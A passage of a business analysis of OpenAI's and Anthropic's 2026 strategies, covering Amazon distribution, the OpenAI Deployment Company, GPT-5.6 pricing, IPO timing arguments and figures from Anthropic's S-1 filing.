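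The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) doubted that concentrating on fewer products would solve what he saw as OpenAI's deeper problem, that it still had no clear competitive advantage. Evans saw the browser, the video app and the rest as attempts to find something more durable than a model that rivals can match. Frontier is arguably another such attempt. At the end of July, OpenAI still listed ChatGPT Work (its ChatGPT product for office tasks), Codex and the API separately when it announced where customers could use its models.

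### Selling through Amazon

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allowed it to offer some products on any cloud, but API products developed with other companies had to stay on Microsoft's Azure. Dresser wrote in April that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Amazon's Bedrock service (Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026)). Amazon had recently announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and a deal to be the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier.

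On 27 April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they normally reach Azure first (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped, at $38 billion according to Rolfes. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's models.

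The next day Amazon opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models and Codex on Bedrock. Customers could pay for them out of existing spending commitments to Amazon. For example, a retailer that has promised to spend $10 million on Amazon's cloud this year but is on track to spend $9 million will owe the last million anyway, so it can spend that money on Codex at no extra cost. The prices match OpenAI's own, according to Amazon (2026).

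Dresser described demand through Amazon as "frankly staggering" in a memo written two weeks before the preview, so the phrase can only have referred to customers' interest and early negotiations. General sales on Bedrock began in June. Claude was already available there, so the change mostly removed a disadvantage for OpenAI.

### Engineers inside the customer's business

OpenAI based its most expensive new venture on the view that many companies buy AI and then fail to use it. In early April Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to this venture with private equity firms, which was already valued at a reported $10 billion before new investment (Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026)). OpenAI launched it as the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May (OpenAI, 2026). Lightcap left OpenAI in August.

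OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company and controls it. The venture started with more than $4 billion from a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. Goldman Sachs and SoftBank Corp. are founding partners, and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company also invested. If outsiders supplied $4 billion and the $10 billion valuation held, they own about 29 per cent.

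A project starts with a short study of where AI could help the customer most. The customer's managers then choose a few workflows. The Deployment Company's engineers work inside the customer's organization to build and test systems for those workflows, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data and internal controls. To staff the Deployment Company, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consulting firm founded in 2023. Tomoro had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and its clients included Tesco and Virgin Atlantic.

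The investors' access to potential customers matters as much as their money. Together they back more than 2,000 businesses, and a private equity firm can press the companies it owns to try a product. According to Axios, such deals are usually a bet that these companies will come to depend on a lab's models and become large customers. A fund that owns part of the Deployment Company also has a financial reason to recommend it, whether or not OpenAI's model is the best for the job.

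The number of engineers limits how many projects the venture can take on. If a project takes five engineers three months, Tomoro's 150 could finish about 120 a year, enough for 6 per cent of those 2,000 businesses. OpenAI planned to use part of the $4 billion to buy more firms like Tomoro. Engineers' time is costly, so the venture probably has to make its money from systems that keep using OpenAI's models after the engineers leave.

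### GPT-5.6 and the price cuts

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June and released them generally on 9 July, both on Bedrock and through its own products. Sol was the flagship, Terra was for everyday work and Luna was the cheap, fast model for high-volume use. OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI emphasized coding in the launch, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*. A new "ultra" setting had four agents work on a task in parallel.

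On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent, and left Sol's unchanged. The table applies the old and new prices to the coding session used earlier, in which the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000.

| Model | Input and output price at launch, per million tokens | Price from 30 July | Session at launch | Session from 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 and $30 | unchanged | $0.70 | $0.70 |
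| Terra | $2.50 and $15 | $2 and $12 | $0.35 | $0.28 |
| Luna | $1 and $6 | $0.20 and $1.20 | $0.14 | $0.03 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributed the price cuts to efficiency and suggested uses such as analysing documents in bulk and sorting customer enquiries. Competition was surely another reason. Companies were trying to reduce their AI bills, and some had turned to cheaper Chinese models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

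PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) called the price war "a trap", because a cheap model that fails more often can cost more once someone has to fix its mistakes. The arithmetic supports this for coding. Luna costs 67 cents less per session than Sol, but if each failure takes ten minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10, and Luna loses its advantage once it fails on 7 more tasks in every 100 than Sol. Sorting enquiries is different, since a mistake may cost very little to correct. OpenAI seems to have made the same distinction, cutting the price of Luna, its bulk model, the most and leaving Sol's unchanged. But customers now had to use five times as many Luna tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.

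### A change of focus or a retreat

Simo publicly presented the new strategy as a normal stage in a company's life, writing that companies explore and then refocus, and that when new bets such as Codex start to work "it's very important to double down on them". Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, was harsher, writing that OpenAI had lost share in the best part of the market while owing $1.15 trillion for infrastructure, and would probably have to delay its IPO until 2027.

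The two accounts agree more about the cause than their tone suggests. Simo told staff that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call", and Dresser conceded in a memo that an early focus on coding had given Anthropic a head start. OpenAI was reacting to a rival, but it also had a fast-growing product to concentrate on.

They disagree about how much time OpenAI has. Rolfes argued that its computing bills are fixed while its revenue can fall, and put the Oracle contract alone at $60 billion a year from 2027. Munster said the contracts depend on OpenAI's growth, in which case slower sales would also mean smaller bills. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the contracts. Rolfes calculated a total by adding up separate deals, but by June had acknowledged that the figures overlap. Roytburg put the commitments at roughly $600 billion, which is still about 26 times the first quarter's annualised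 revenue.

Two of Rolfes's arguments are weaker. Rolfes treated Altman and Friar's denial of a rift as evidence that there was one, but executives who had no rift would deny it too. Rolfes also compared OpenAI's 88 per cent enterprise retention unfavourably with the net revenue retention of over 120 per cent that software investors look for. If the 88 per cent is the share of customers who stay for a year, it can never exceed 100, whereas net revenue retention can because it includes increases in customers' spending. For example, if 100 customers spent the same amount and 88 of them stayed and doubled their spending, net revenue retention would be 176 per cent.

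Rolfes's forecast of continuing losses was based on a gross margin of 33 per cent, which means OpenAI kept 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of providing its services. The margin was 39 per cent in the first quarter, according to the shareholder documents reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. That is an improvement, but still below the 42 to 54 per cent that Rolfes thought OpenAI needed to break even.

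Neither side had results from the new strategy by July. The first quarter ended 15 days after the *Journal*'s report, so its revenue reflects decisions OpenAI made before the change. Some of the growth in Codex users came afterwards, but it doesn't show how many were paying companies or how many had left Claude Code. Rolfes said that meeting any two of four conditions would justify a better rating for OpenAI. These included a gross margin above 40 per cent in the second or third quarter, and more than half of revenue from enterprise and API customers. The revenue condition is almost the same as the target Dresser had set for the end of the year.

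## Two confidential filings and OpenAI's delay, January to September 2026

Early in 2026 OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic, but it hoped to go public first. At the end of January the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI wanted to list in the fourth quarter, had begun informal talks with banks and had hired finance executives to prepare. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, suggested that OpenAI was hurrying because investors might prefer the company closer to a profit. Anthropic had told investors that it might break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

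By the end of June OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and Anthropic was on course to list first.

### The spring funding rounds

Both companies raised large sums privately before they filed. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of "committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. More than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks.

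OpenAI did not have all of this money yet. Amazon owed $15 billion by the end of March, but the other $35 billion depended on later events, according to securities filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. One is a milestone redacted in the filings, and the other is an IPO. Once OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has filed confidentially, Amazon has until four weeks after the notice or five business days after the S-1 becomes public, whichever is later, to pay. A confidential filing alone therefore could not force Amazon to pay, and delaying the public S-1 until 2027 would probably delay the $35 billion too. SoftBank and Nvidia planned to pay in three instalments, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

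On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation. Cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of that funding, so $50 billion was new. Anthropic's valuation had been $380 billion in February, as Quartz (2026) noted, and was now higher than OpenAI's.

### Two filings in eight days

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, four days after the funding round. Futurum took the timing as a clear signal that Anthropic meant the round to be its last private fundraising, and expected a listing as early as October. A draft S-1 takes longer than four days to write, so Anthropic must have been preparing it while negotiating with the private investors. Anthropic committed to very little in the announcement, saying only that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors.

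OpenAI followed on 8 June. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not decided when to list and said it might wait a while, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

Altman was a little more definite with staff, telling them in a message the same day that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). He also wrote that delaying the IPO could be an advantage if OpenAI's models started to build better models by themselves, as Newswav's *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'* reported. The cost of computing capacity might instead bring the listing forward.

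### Altman's price and Friar's date

Altman and Friar had reportedly disagreed about the IPO date for months. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Friar had told associates OpenAI was aiming for 2027. The following week she said publicly that an IPO was "not on the cards right now", according to NDTV's *IPO Not On The Cards*. Early in 2026 she told some colleagues that the company would not be ready that year. She cited the procedural and organisational work still to do and the risk from OpenAI's spending commitments, according to a passage from The Information quoted by the newsletter writer Ed Zitron.

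Altman wanted to list OpenAI in the fourth quarter, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, while Rolfes wrote that Altman was planning for September. Asked in December 2025 whether he was excited to run a public company, Altman answered "0%", but said OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would eventually cross "all of the shareholder limits" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*). US law generally requires a company to publish regular accounts once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, not counting staff paid in shares. OpenAI could therefore take on many of a listed company's duties without raising money from a listing.

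On 25 June the *New York Times* reported, citing three people involved, that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027. Its advisers had given Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower valuation. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. His insistence on that valuation moved the company towards 2027, the date Friar wanted for other reasons.

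The *Times* report came 17 days after OpenAI announced its filing, probably before the SEC had sent its first comments, so Rolfes went too far in concluding in July that "the constraint was never about readiness". Rolfes reasoned that OpenAI had completed its filing and hired its banks, and so had only the price left to settle.

Altman's $1 trillion target was also closer to OpenAI's existing valuation than some reports implied. It was 17 per cent above the $852 billion valuation that included the March investors' money. Quartz compared it with the $730 billion valuation from before that investment, which made the gap 37 per cent.

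SoftBank's shares fell about 13 per cent the day after the report. SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI. It also had a $40 billion bridge loan to repay in March 2027, Quartz reported. If OpenAI had listed in mid-September with the usual 180-day lock-up, SoftBank could have started selling its shares in OpenAI that month.

At an all-hands meeting on 19 August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026)). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility. She said it was fine if Anthropic went public first, adding that "we are running our own race" (Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’*). Two anonymous people described her remarks to CNBC. The remarks were guidance to employees and did not bind the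 company. Her timeline ran to December 2027, while the one-year period in Altman's June message ended in June 2027.

Neither company had published its S-1 by the end of September.

### What SpaceX's shares did

The advisers cited SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, as their main evidence for caution. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, raising more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It was the largest IPO up to then. The prices below are from Rolfes.

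| SpaceX share price, June 2026 | Price | Compared with the offering price |
|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $135 | |
| First day's close | $160.95 | up 19% |
| Highest price during trading | $225.64 | up 67% |
| Close on the day of that high | $201.80 | up 49% |
| Lowest price after the high, 23 June | $147.11 | up 9% |
| Close on 25 June, the day of the *Times* report | about $153 | up 13% |

News reports described this as a weak performance. Someone who bought near the top, at $225, had lost about a third of their money within days, but investors who bought in the IPO itself were still 13 per cent ahead. SpaceX kept the $85 billion it had raised regardless of the later share price.

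The fall in SpaceX's shares mattered to OpenAI because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. An offering at that price would need many small investors, and the advisers doubted that they would show much enthusiasm. SpaceX's record was a good reason to doubt that OpenAI could list at $1 trillion in the autumn and hold that value. It was much weaker evidence that OpenAI couldn't list at all, because SpaceX had just sold far more stock than all US IPOs in 2025 combined, which Rolfes put at roughly $45 billion. SpaceX is also a poor comparison for a company that sells AI models, because much of its business is rockets and satellites.

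The shares were still trading unevenly in August, and CNBC listed them among OpenAI investors' worries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*.

### The case for listing first

Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, said in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the first company to list "gets to define 'the playing field'". The first company influences which companies investors compare it with and which measures they use, and the second has to accept those terms or explain why it is different. Analysts worried most about the multiple, a company's market value divided by its revenue. If Anthropic listed at 20 times its revenue, fund managers would ask OpenAI to justify a higher multiple.

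Money was another reason to hurry. Nolan thought the first company to list could capture most of the pent-up demand for shares in businesses that only do AI, since few were available. Rolfes estimated that the large companies waiting to list were worth more than $3 trillion combined. Selling even a modest part of each would mean well over $150 billion of new shares, and the last to list might find that investors had already spent their money. Amazon's $35 billion gave OpenAI an extra incentive.

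Listed shares would also help both companies hire people and buy other businesses. In the summer, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the March valuation, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. This was a partial substitute for a listing because it let some staff sell shares without waiting for an IPO, but it covered less than 1 per cent of the company and used OpenAI's own cash. It also did not help OpenAI use its shares to buy other businesses.

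Altman held this view for the first half of the year, provided the price was right. Anthropic never publicly argued for going first, but it kept to its schedule under some strain. Rogelberg reported that in June the US government ordered the company to suspend its new Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic would do better to time its IPO to Claude's capabilities and a settlement with the government than to OpenAI's plans.

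### The case for waiting

Friar's argument about readiness was the most practical. OpenAI would have to explain its computing contracts in detail in an S-1, and would be liable for any serious error. It had changed its account of those contracts within months, from about $1.4 trillion of commitments in autumn 2025 to about $600 billion of spending by 2030, though the two figures measure different things. Buyer also saw an advantage in going second, because a company can learn from the trouble the first one has.

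OpenAI also faced comparison with Anthropic, which was expecting its first quarterly operating profit. A prospectus in autumn 2026 would have led with OpenAI's accounts for 2025, when it had an operating loss of about $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Rolfes argued that by waiting until 2027, OpenAI could lead with its 2026 results instead.

By August this argument looked weaker. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, according to a *Journal* report cited by The Next Web, so it had lost slightly more in six months than in the whole of 2025. Its revenue rose only 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's more than doubled to about $11.6 billion. The third quarter looked more encouraging. Friar's slides showed OpenAI's run rate up another 35 per cent so far, and CNBC put it above $40 billion. A 2027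 prospectus would show a much bigger company, but probably also a bigger loss.

Could OpenAI afford to wait? The projections Rolfes cited in July were a little worse than February's, with a burn of $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027:

- cash at the end of March 2026: $73 billion
- less the burn for the rest of 2026: $27 billion − $3.7 billion = $23.3 billion
- less shares bought from employees: $7 billion
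- cash at the end of 2026: about $43 billion

At $63 billion a year, $43 billion lasts about eight months, until roughly the start of September 2027. Later instalments from SoftBank and Nvidia would extend that period, perhaps into 2028. Capital spending, which Rolfes said the burn figures leave out, would shorten it. Friar was right that the March round gave OpenAI flexibility, but it gave less than an unconditional $122 billion would have, because $35 billion was tied mainly to an IPO or the undisclosed milestone.

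Sam Lessin of the investment firm Slow Ventures went further and told CNBC that OpenAI "probably can stay private". It could do so for a year, but after that it would need more private money, in amounts that only a handful of investors can supply. The largest of them had already put in tens of billions.

### Was waiting OpenAI's greatest risk?

Rolfes made the best-known case against delay in a PitchBook note of 28 April titled "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait". Rolfes wrote that whichever company listed first would set the multiple for the whole sector, and called the danger of entering a valuation framework set by rivals "the highest-stakes consequence of waiting". But Rolfes also considered mid- to late 2027 the realistic window for OpenAI, because investors would need several more quarters of results.

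The claim about multiples can still be tested with figures that were public by September. The table divides each company's spring valuation by its run rate, first with the run rates Rolfes used in July and then with those reported in August. Anthropic's run rate includes the cloud providers' share of sales, so the last row subtracts 30 per cent from it, as Rolfes did.

| | Valuation | Run rate used in July | Multiple | Run rate reported in August | Multiple |
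|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 | $40 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, as reported | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | $65 billion | 15 |
| Anthropic, less 30% | $965 billion | $33 billion | 29 | $46 billion | 21 |

On the July figures, OpenAI would be worth about $510 billion at Anthropic's reported multiple, 40 per cent below its March valuation. By August the gap had narrowed, and with the 30 per cent deduction it had disappeared. Part of the change is due to the $25 billion figure being out of date by July. It came from OpenAI's statement in March that it was earning $2 billion a month.

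The deduction is probably too large, though. Rolfes had guessed that sales through Amazon and Google made up 15 to 30 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so deducting 30 per cent assumes that the cloud providers keep nearly all the revenue from those sales. With a deduction of 15 per cent, Anthropic's August multiple is about 17.5 and OpenAI would be worth $700 billion. That is still well short of Altman's floor and 18 per cent below what investors paid in March, so the danger Rolfes identified was real.

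But listing first would not have removed it. In June, OpenAI was expected to list in September and Anthropic in October. Investors already knew Anthropic's private valuation and run rate, and in September they would also have had OpenAI's audited losses, so they could have done this arithmetic before buying any shares. Going second could even help OpenAI, because a high price for Anthropic would raise the multiple investors applied to OpenAI. With the 15 per cent deduction and the August run rates, Anthropic would have to be worth about $1.4 trillion for OpenAI to be worth $1 trillion at the same multiple.

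The better argument against waiting was about cash. Selling 5 per cent of OpenAI at the March valuation would have raised about $43 billion and brought in Amazon's $35 billion. That $78 billion is more than the cash OpenAI held at the end of March. Altman turned down a listing below $1 trillion, but the same 5 per cent at $1 trillion would have raised $50 billion, only $7 billion more. The higher valuation would help existing shareholders, who would give up less of the company for each dollar raised, much more than it would help OpenAI pay its bills.

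OpenAI's losses were a greater risk than whether it listed before or after Anthropic. They grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, and they would have continued whichever company listed first. Rolfes largely agreed by July, writing that "nothing forces the calendar" and that OpenAI could delay because it had the money. Around the same time, Rolfes told Morningstar that OpenAI was under capital pressure and needed the public markets to support its spending. Both can be true over different periods. OpenAI had enough cash to put off listing in autumn 2026, but if share prices were low in 2027, it would face the same choice again while burning more than twice as much cash a year.

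## What Anthropic's prospectus showed about its business, October and November 2026

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, while OpenAI's draft remained confidential. The accounts in Anthropic's S-1 stopped at 30 June, and the company left the total of its compute commitments blank, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). On 2 November it filed an amendment with the missing total and unaudited third-quarter results. The prospectus also covers voting control and the dangers of Anthropic's models, and it gives the customer and cost figures that analysts had been guessing at all year.

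### Growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The table also includes late 2025. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on the quarter before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
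| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth rate fell by two thirds in a single quarter, and the company added less revenue in dollars than it had in the spring. But revenue had grown at almost the same rate at the end of 2025, so growth in the first half of 2026 may have been unusually fast. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.6 in a year.

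In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) mostly blamed the models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. These explanations are plausible, but none is quantified.

Anthropic reported that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back gives growth of 52 per cent, so lower prices and discounts account for only 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell.

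Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. The October rate is equivalent to $20 billion a quarter, 18 per cent above third-quarter revenue. To grow 47 per cent again, Anthropic would need about $25 billion in the fourth quarter, so it would have to add customers or usage quickly in November and December. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up, while Anthropic wrote that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period".

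### Large customers supply most of the revenue

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million and about 250 passed $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of the customers counted are organisations, but some are individuals who use Claude professionally.

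The 11,900 larger customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue over those twelve months, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Roughly 10,000 of the 11,900 spent less than $1 million each, or at most $10 billion together. The other 1,900 must therefore have spent at least $16 billion, or about 46 per cent of Anthropic's total revenue.

These counts are low for a company growing so fast because they include only money that customers have already spent. A customer that started in August at $300,000 a month had spent only $600,000 by the end of September, so it is not in the $1 million group even though it is spending at a rate of $3.6 million a year.

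Claude Enterprise costs employers less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses it for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A company would need more than 11,000 such employees to spend $10 million a year. Some consultancies and banks have that many, but most of the 250 largest accounts probably spend mainly on coding agents or on running products they have built on the API.

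The five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of revenue (around $8.3 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, two customers, which Anthropic did not name, had supplied 12 per cent each. Some investors guessed that these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026). If so, about a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from products whose users can choose a GPT or Gemini model instead.

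Anthropic has become less dependent on a few customers since then. No customer supplied more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The top five supplied 21 per cent of third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra's figures. Their share for the full nine months was 25 per cent, which implies about 29 per cent in the first half.

### Net revenue retention of 900 per cent

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September, meaning that a fixed group of customers was paying about nine times what it had paid a year earlier. At that rate, ten customers who had each paid $100,000 in the earlier period would now be paying about $9 million in total.

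| Customers | Each pays now | Together they pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 that cancelled | $0 | $0 |
| 5 that use it more | $400,000 | $2 million |
| 2 that use it across the company | $1 million | $2 million |
| 1 that built a product on it | $5 million | $5 million |
| All 10 | | $9 million |

The group paid $1 million before and pays $9 million now, so its net revenue retention is 900 per cent. But a fifth of the customers have left, and one customer accounts for more than half of the current revenue. Without that customer, retention would be 444 per cent. An investor therefore can't infer from high net revenue retention how many customers are satisfied.

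Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier. If the 900 per cent compares the same two quarters, about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion came from existing customers and the other $4.5 billion from those who joined during the year. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers using Claude far more.

In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated retention at 140 per cent, with an upper bound of 170 per cent, and described the estimate as conservative. Those figures would be excellent for ordinary software, where customers spend more mainly by buying seats for more employees, but spending on coding agents can grow much faster than headcount.

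The 900 per cent retention rate will almost certainly fall, because next year's comparison starts from a much larger base. To repeat it, the ten customers above would have to pay $81 million, and Anthropic's existing customers as a whole would have to pay about $153 billion in the third quarter of 2027, a rate of more than $600 billion a year. Revenue from existing customers also can't exceed total revenue. So if total revenue keeps growing at 47 per cent a quarter, retention a year from now can be 464 per cent at most, even if Anthropic wins no new customers. A fall to 300 per cent would still mean that existing customers had tripled their spending.

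### How a $974 million profit became a $567 million loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

Those two costs add up to $7.0 billion, but the result worsened by only $1.5 billion because they are total costs for the quarter and higher revenue covered most of them. The table shows the changes. Its second-quarter compute figure is based on Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute spending.

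| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | +$5.4 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | +$4.3 billion |
| All other operating costs | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| Operating result | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss | −$1.5 billion |

Compute costs rose by about 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The donation charge accounted for most of the rise in other costs, and without that charge Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

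Anthropic wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, but did not give a percentage in its explanation of the loss. If the premium was 13 per cent, the same capacity would have cost about $4.4 billion at long-term rates, and the saving would have been enough to cancel the loss.

Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). It rents short-term capacity when customers or its own researchers need more than it ordered. It therefore arranged its long-term capacity for the third quarter of 2026 in the spring or summer of 2025, when quarterly revenue was at most $1.4 billion, and is unlikely to have ordered enough to support quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

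Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the charitable charges. This margin fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent, mostly because the company rented computers at short notice, though adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Investors have reason to be wary of a measure that leaves out pay in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. But the measure is useful here because it excludes the donations and still includes the cost of computing.

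### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was about 40 times its operating loss because of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a fund lends a company $100 million in return for a note that converts into 10 million shares. The shares are worth $10 each at first, so the note is worth about what the fund lent. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300 million, because the fund can exchange it for shares of that value. If the company carries the note at its current value, it must record the $200 million increase in what it owes as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

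Changes in the value of the notes and similar financing instruments made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion loss. The operating loss was $0.6 billion, and other items made up the rest. The notes also caused most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) reported. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in those six months, which made the notes more valuable and increased the loss.

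The charge reflects a real cost to the company's other shareholders, who in the example give up shares worth $300 million for a loan of $100 million. But a buyer who values Anthropic on a share count that includes the converted notes has already accounted for this cost. The charges stop once the notes become shares, and Mowshowitz regarded them as effectively converted by October.

Cash flow is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Cash flow was positive despite a $1.3 billion operating loss for the same months because donation charges and pay in shares use no cash and some customers pay in advance. However, operating cash flow excludes spending on buildings and equipment, so it can make the finances of a company that is building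 data centres look stronger than they are.

### Price cuts and customers who broke the rules

The $600 million effect of lower prices was small next to third-quarter revenue, but it covers only the months to 30 September, so it excludes November's 20 per cent cut in the price of Anthropic's top model. After a cut of that size, customers must use 25 per cent more tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from the model.

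Better models can reduce spending too. Anthropic stated in its S-1 that Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer would have to give Opus 5.5 two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Anthropic's profit may fall less than its revenue, because a model that finishes a task in fewer tokens also needs less compute, which a price cut alone would not achieve.

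Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, but EconoTimes pointed out that it did not predict losing all of this revenue. Some of these customers may start to follow the rules.

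Cutting off the customers behind 7 per cent of its third-quarter revenue would have cost Anthropic $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the revenue it added in that period. It would also have freed computing capacity when Anthropic was renting $5.0 billion of extra capacity at high prices. The 7 per cent estimate covers only the customers Anthropic has caught, so the true share is probably higher.

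### $895 billion of commitments and $13.8 billion of contracts

According to the amendment, Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including contracts it signed after 30 September. Nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion is for Google's cloud, up from the $114.5 billion Anthropic had reported a week earlier.

Earlier reports gave lower totals. At the start of October, QbitAI relayed that Reuters had seen a draft prospectus with at least $518 billion of commitments over ten years, 80 per cent of which could not be cancelled. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) gave a total of as much as $750 billion, based on the S-1 of 26 October and including leases of computing chips. The totals cover different sets of contracts, so the gaps between them only roughly indicate how much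 Anthropic signed in October.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has not yet recognised. Many customers can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, and Spellbook and Rippling had already shown how easily a customer can move its spending to OpenAI. Anthropic must pay for most of its computers whether or not anyone uses them.

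The 65 to 1 ratio between the $895 billion in commitments and the $13.8 billion in contracted revenue exaggerates the problem. The commitments run until 2045, while Anthropic expects to recognise about 75 per cent of the contracted revenue within a year, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026). The $13.8 billion also leaves out most metered use, much of which will very likely continue.

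The payment schedule allows a fairer comparison.

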